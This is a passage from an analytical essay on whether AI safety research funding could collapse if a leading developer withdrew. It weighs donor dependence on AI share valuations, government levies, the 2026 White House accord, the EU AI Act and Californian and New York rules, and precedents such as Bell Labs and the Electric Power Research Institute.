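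The break-in may have had little to do with this difference. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's, which could by itself explain investors' reluctance. Still, a general loss of trust in AI companies should have hurt both. Voters and legislators have less reason to study each company's accounts, so they might distinguish less between companies.

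Even if an accident led to new rules for everyone, those rules could partly make up the original shortfall. Tariffs in the 1930s made the loss of trade worse, but a law requiring outside testing would make developers, including the one that withdrew, pay for some of the work that had lapsed.

### Funding that falls when AI valuations fall

Kindleberger wanted a stabiliser that lent more in a slump. Much of the funding that AI safety researchers hope to receive would instead shrink in a slump, because it comes from people who own shares in AI companies.

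In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview published in Semafor in September, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, projected new American giving of "$40-ish billion dollars a year" if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares in 2026. The figure assumes that donors spend 10 percent of their assets annually. It builds on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would produce $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger's figure covers every cause, including health and animal welfare, so AI safety would get only part of it.

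Half of the condition has now been met. Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), but OpenAI has postponed its own to the first half of 2027. Although the OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, the delay may make the shares harder to turn into grants.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a speaker called Alexander, probably Alexander Berger, put the new philanthropic assets at perhaps $400 billion "at current valuations". The table starts from that figure and shows the effect of valuations halving while donors still hold their shares.

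| | Before the fall | After valuations halve |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' assets | $400 billion | $200 billion |
| Giving at 10 percent a year | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of assets needed to keep giving $40 billion | 10% | 20% |
| Share of OpenAI that investors receive for $20 billion | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The last row shows that after the same fall, OpenAI would have to give up about twice as much of the company to raise the same money. It might also have to pay staff more in cash, because their shares would be worth less. Safety grants to outsiders bring in no revenue, so they would be easy to cut. A nonprofit that lost a developer's support and turned to foundations could then find the foundations cutting back too.

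The two companies might also get into trouble at the same time. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the AI market is concentrated and has circular financing deals, in which a supplier may invest in a developer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If one developer ran short of cash, its supplier could lose sales and the value of its investment, and have less to invest in other developers.

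Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. This overstates how much today's funding depends on those valuations, because most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Of the funders on Manifund's list, the OpenAI Foundation most clearly depends on a leading developer's value. It is expected to provide 13 percent of the 2026 total, so halving its giving would reduce the total by about 7 percent.

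The dependence would grow if the new money arrived. If 2 percent of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, it would add $800 million to the $1,852 million Manifund expects for 2026, and at least 40 percent of the new total would depend on AI shares. If valuations then halved and donors cut their giving in proportion, funding would fall by about a fifth. It would still be higher than in 2026, but organisations that had hired because of the new money might have to lay people off.

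Donors could limit a fall in funding by selling shares once a company has listed and holding the money in something safer, although insiders often have to wait some months before selling. A foundation can also spend a larger share of its assets in a bad year, as the table shows, but it may not feel able to, even if it wants to stabilise funding. After the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy helped some of the grantees left without funding but paused most of its other new commitments.

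Developers also have a financial cushion. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion of its own shares at $83 each, raising roughly $92 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). A later fall in the share price wouldn't reduce that cash. Some donors have also deliberately limited their financial exposure to AI companies. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy work affects.

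A crash would probably slow AI development as well, since developers would have less to spend on chips. Safety researchers would have less money but more time before the next powerful model. This makes the situation less like the 1930s, when a shortage of foreign loans did not reduce the need for them.

Safety fears could delay donations that depend on selling shares in AI companies. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was putting safety ahead of an early listing. Weak investor interest later gave it a commercial reason to wait. If a serious accident stopped AI companies from listing at all, donors would find it hardest to sell their shares just when outside researchers most needed support.

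### Whether a withdrawal would prompt others to act

A leader's exit might alarm others into giving more rather than less, much as several would-be successors to the CVE catalogue came forward after it nearly lost its contract. Spending on AI safety rose sharply in 2026, which raises the question of whether anyone's departure caused the increase.

It seems a shortfall would not spread to Coefficient, the biggest donor. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient's total giving had already grown by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and by September 2026 it was on course for $2 billion. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Tuna gave two reasons for the expansion, neither of which involved a developer cutting back. She and Moskovitz were nearing the rate at which they planned to spend down their fortune, which left the organisation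 free to serve other donors, and those donors had supplied more than $200 million in 2025.

The other increases have similar explanations. The OpenAI Foundation began giving to AI safety because it had acquired a very large stake in OpenAI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gained a second major donor. Astralis said in August that it had raised more than $60 million in 2026, but it planned to expand work in Asia and Europe that other funders had neglected. These funders had more money to give, and some had a gap to fill, but no departing developer had left that gap.

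Visible danger may have mattered more. Berger told Smith that what Coefficient's staff had predicted years earlier was now happening. On 9 September, two weeks after METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million each. The timing doesn't show that the break-in caused the launch. But if alarming events do lead donors to give more, a leader's withdrawal might too, provided donors saw it as dangerous.

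Governments seem less likely to cover a shortfall. Manifund lists only one government-run grant fund, the Alignment Project, among the field's main sources of money, and a second round looks unlikely this year. Berger said that government safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, which would limit how quickly they could take over a developer's work even with a bigger budget.

The growth in 2026 therefore shows that new money can appear, but it is a poor test of how people would react to a withdrawal, because no leading developer withdrew. The reaction would probably depend on how visible the exit was. A public announcement that a company was closing its safety programme would give donors, rivals and governments something to respond to, which the slow wind-down of the AI Safety Fund has not done.

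## Where the comparison between firms and states fails

When Britain could no longer pay to support Greece and Turkey, nobody could order the United States to take over. AI companies, by contrast, operate under governments that can tax them, order them to cooperate or pay for the research directly. They also rise and fall faster than great powers, have shareholders to satisfy, and may break antitrust law if they coordinate too closely with rivals. Some of these differences make a Kindleberger Trap less likely among companies than among states, but others make it more likely.

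### Governments can make companies contribute

As Kindleberger pointed out, no government can tax other countries. But a government can make free riders at home contribute through a compulsory levy. For instance, anyone who sells cattle in the United States has to pay a dollar a head toward the beef industry's shared research and advertising. A 0.5 percent levy on AI companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $500 million a year, nearly as much as all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

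Sometimes the threat of a levy is enough to make firms fund shared research. In the early 1970s, US senators proposed a tax on electricity to pay for a federal research agency. The utilities responded by setting up a joint body, the Electric Power Research Institute, and funding it voluntarily. Their contributions fell in the 1990s, when states began opening electricity markets to competition and the utilities started to see one another as rivals.

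A levy on AI developers would make the trap much less likely, because a company that dropped its voluntary work would still have to pay. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have such a levy, and new laws take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on the most capable models until August 2026. A set of tests that lost 40 percent of its value each year would have about 7 percent left after a wait that long. A government can increase an existing grant programme much faster, but it can also cut one, as the United States did with health aid.

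### The White House accord

American federal policy relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

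The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By the end of that month, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

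Nobody can enforce any of this in court. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The task force overseeing it has taken a sterner tone. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. Seven companies, including Inflection, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection then stopped competing to build the most capable models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had made the commitments, based on what they had publicly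 disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, though outsiders gain little from safety work they can't see.

The 2026 accord has a similar limitation. It should make a company less likely to stop checking its own models, but the auditors report to the company's board and need not publish anything. The part closest to shared safety work is a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. The accord could even temporarily reduce public research if six companies looking for auditors in the same month hire people who would otherwise have published their findings.

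The government's own reviews of models are also voluntary and mostly private. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies may give national security agencies early access to a model, but the agencies can't block its release. In August, the leading companies agreed to a framework for these reviews. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

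### Which laws require testing or disclosure

The EU and California have binding rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these rules with the accord and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, and enforceable since August | Required, but the developer may do it | Mainly the Commission's AI Office |
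| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | By outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Mainly the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January | The developer assesses catastrophic risks by its own published method | The public sees summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The developer follows its own published safety plan | The public sees the plan, and the state receives incident reports |
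| White House accord | Voluntary | By an internal team and an outside auditor | The company's board |

None of these rules requires a developer to fund shared research. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, comes closest. Companies that sign it "recognise the advantages" of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but do not promise to share them. California's law includes a plan for a public computing cluster that researchers could use, but the plan depends on the state legislature approving the money.

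The European rules could still make shared tools easier to pay for. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" (roughly, one of the most capable models) must test it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Each of these developers therefore has a legal reason to want such tools kept up to date. In the earlier example of the $10 million testing tool, if avoiding a fine tripled the tool's value to each company, two companies could pay for it instead of six.

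The EU's fines are large enough to matter. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher of the two applies, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.002 percent of that developer's turnover.

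The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This is an exception to the rule that outsiders see only what a developer chooses to show them. But the act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, so other researchers might learn almost nothing from a forced inspection, even if the regulator learns a great deal. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so these rules may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research, even if it is the company's most capable.

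Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July to cover every large developer that sells in Europe. That month, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

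The Code asks for more independent testing than the act does. Its signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions of released models with fewer safeguards. But Meta refused to sign, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could make a shortage of evaluators worse. If support for evaluators fell and some of them closed, more companies could truthfully say they couldn't find one.

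Legal duties therefore make it unlikely that a large developer selling in Europe or California would stop testing its models altogether. They do much less to protect the research and tools it shares with others.

### Companies can lose the lead, be bought or fail

The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but the United States didn't take over as stabiliser until after 1945. Companies can overtake each other much faster. In autumn 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion, but by November 2026 Anthropic's market value exceeded the valuation OpenAI was seeking.

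When several companies have similar models and a great deal of money, at least one can probably afford to take over the funding, which makes one part of the trap less likely. But a company that overtakes a rival in capability doesn't automatically take on the rival's grants or open tools, and it may want to spend everything on staying ahead.

Rapid turnover also makes agreements harder to keep. Suppose the six companies sharing the $10 million testing tool have to pay that amount every year. A company that stops paying saves its $1.67 million share in the first year, if the other five cover for it, but loses its net gain of about $330,000 in every later year because they then end the deal. If p is the chance that the company will still need the tool a year later, and it ignores interest, it does better to keep paying when:

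0.33 × p / (1 − p) > 1.67

A company gains from keeping an agreement to fund shared safety research only if its chance of failing, being bought or leaving the field is below about one in six each year. Governments can expect to deal with one another for decades, which gives them a stronger reason to keep such an agreement.

A company may also withdraw involuntarily. A new government normally inherits its predecessor's treaties, but someone who buys a bankrupt company's models need not keep its voluntary promises to researchers. Turnover among companies therefore probably makes withdrawals more frequent, but makes any one withdrawal less likely to leave a gap nobody can afford to fill.

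### Shareholders and competition law

Shareholders can object when a firm spends money mainly to help outsiders, although voters can also object when a government does. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The directors can therefore defend spending on safety research that earns nothing. But under the law of Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, so a researcher who has lost a grant can't.

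Grants cost these companies so little that shareholders may not care about them. Model access and published findings could cost far more if they revealed a fault that drove customers away. Shareholder pressure is therefore more likely to end model access and publication, which other donors can't replace, than to end grants.

Competition law limits what rivals can do together if one of them leaves. American and European law both prohibit agreements that unduly restrict competition, but they are fairly tolerant of joint research. The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition. If the venture has notified the government, anyone who sues it successfully can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Several developers could probably pay for a testing tool together without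 much legal risk.

An agreement to delay new models is legally much riskier than one to share research costs, because rivals that jointly hold back their products look like a cartel. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how EU competition law could conflict with several forms of cooperation that AI researchers have proposed. This legal risk matters because, in Gan's model, a common rule on speed reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than extra spending on safety did. If a developer's withdrawal led the others to speed up, they might be free to share research costs but not to agree to slow down.

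Governments can reduce this problem by setting the rule themselves or by exempting an agreement from the law. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main US competition regulators, is helping to lead the group that oversees the White House accord. His involvement may reassure the companies, but it doesn't give them immunity, because state governments and private parties can also bring competition cases.

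In the earlier model of voluntary contributions, two companies would supply more if they merged, but a competition regulator is very unlikely to let two leading AI developers merge for that reason.

### Bell Labs and the break-up of AT&T

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, is probably the best corporate precedent for a dominant supplier of open research. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon worked out the mathematical theory of information there. AT&T could afford this because it was a regulated monopoly, and telephone customers paid for much of the research through their bills, in effect as a tax. AI developers have no income this secure, which is one reason to expect their support for open research to be less reliable than AT&T's was.

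The government also made AT&T share more than it wanted to. In 1956, to settle a competition case, the company agreed to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly free of charge, and to stay out of most other industries. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but none within it, because AT&T still controlled the market that inventors needed to sell in. Published AI safety research could have the same weakness if the people who want to use it still need a developer's permission to study that developer's models.

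In 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle another competition case, and they became seven independent regional firms. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) that American telecommunications patenting then rose by roughly a fifth. Companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase. Bell's successors patented less, although they produced as many top inventions as before.

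This suggests that a dominant company can hold back other people's work, so weakening it leads to more innovation overall. However, a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others, so patent counts are a poor measure of open research. The newcomers may have been developing products that AT&T had kept out of the market, without replacing any of the basic science at Bell Labs.

Bell Labs declined slowly. AT&T kept it after the break-up, but without the monopoly's income the lab moved toward work with nearer-term commercial uses. In 1996 AT&T transferred it to a new company, Lucent, whose business shrank drastically after the technology boom ended in 2000. By 2008, 24 years after the break-up, Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was pulling out of basic physics research. Other researchers had far more time to adjust than they would if an AI developer closed a programme overnight.

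The seven regional companies also formed something like a k-group by jointly owning a new laboratory, Bellcore, which did research and set technical standards for all of them. This worked while they served separate parts of the country. In 1996 a new law opened the way for them to compete with one another, and later that year they agreed to sell Bellcore. Its history, like that of the Electric Power Research Institute, suggests that companies share research more willingly when they aren't rivals. AI developers already compete for the same customers, so they would probably find a joint laboratory harder to sustain.

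### Whether research would be more independent without developers' money

A departing state takes its money and influence with it, and a small country might welcome that if the state had been coercive. Researchers might also welcome a developer's exit, because a company that pays for research into its own products has an interest in the results. It can benefit without falsifying anything, by funding only the questions it would like answered.

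Medicine provides the best evidence that sponsorship matters. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks for flaws in the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Part of it may arise because companies choose to test their most promising products, but AI developers can also choose what outsiders get to test.

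The evidence for AI research is less direct. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) found that most of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows that many researchers have a possible conflict of interest, but not that the money changed their conclusions.

Some funders avoid the conflict. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that it pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. If more researchers had such funding, they would lose little money when a developer withdrew, and they might feel freer to criticise the developer.

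But foundations influence research too. Coefficient Giving usually finds its own grantees instead of waiting for applications, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the researcher's public statements. The fund may have had good reasons, but researchers who rely on a few donors have to consider what those donors will think. If developers left and Coefficient's share of funding grew, dependence on Coefficient would replace some of the field's dependence on companies.

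Independent researchers would also still need the developers' models and knowledge. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2020) describes how universities did more of the science as large American companies retreated from research, but often produced it in a form that companies could not easily turn into products. A university team without contacts at a developer might likewise invent a method for monitoring AI agents that doesn't work on the systems the developer uses.

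The case for independence is therefore strongest when a developer directly pays people to judge its own products. It is much weaker for a pooled fund like the UK's Alignment Project, where OpenAI's money had no influence on the choice of projects. If OpenAI left, researchers there would lose money and gain little freedom. They would gain most if developers kept providing models and data while somebody else chose and paid the researchers.

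### No government can compel every developer

Governments face Kindleberger's problem too. The United States could pass a law binding all six companies that signed the accord, but it couldn't make DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pay for research or submit to tests. The EU's act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but a developer with few European customers could stay out of that market. Governments also compete to attract AI companies, so each may hesitate to impose requirements that the others don't.

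This matters fairly little for research that anyone can use once it is published, because one willing government is enough to fund it. Britain already funds the Alignment Project, and American companies can use the results without paying British taxes. Such programmes don't require other governments' agreement, although those governments may free ride and Britain might stop paying.

Safeguards against misuse are much closer to the problem of the 1930s, because an attacker can use a model from whichever country has the weakest rules. The countries with capable developers would have to agree on common safeguards, and none of them can tax or fine the others for refusing.
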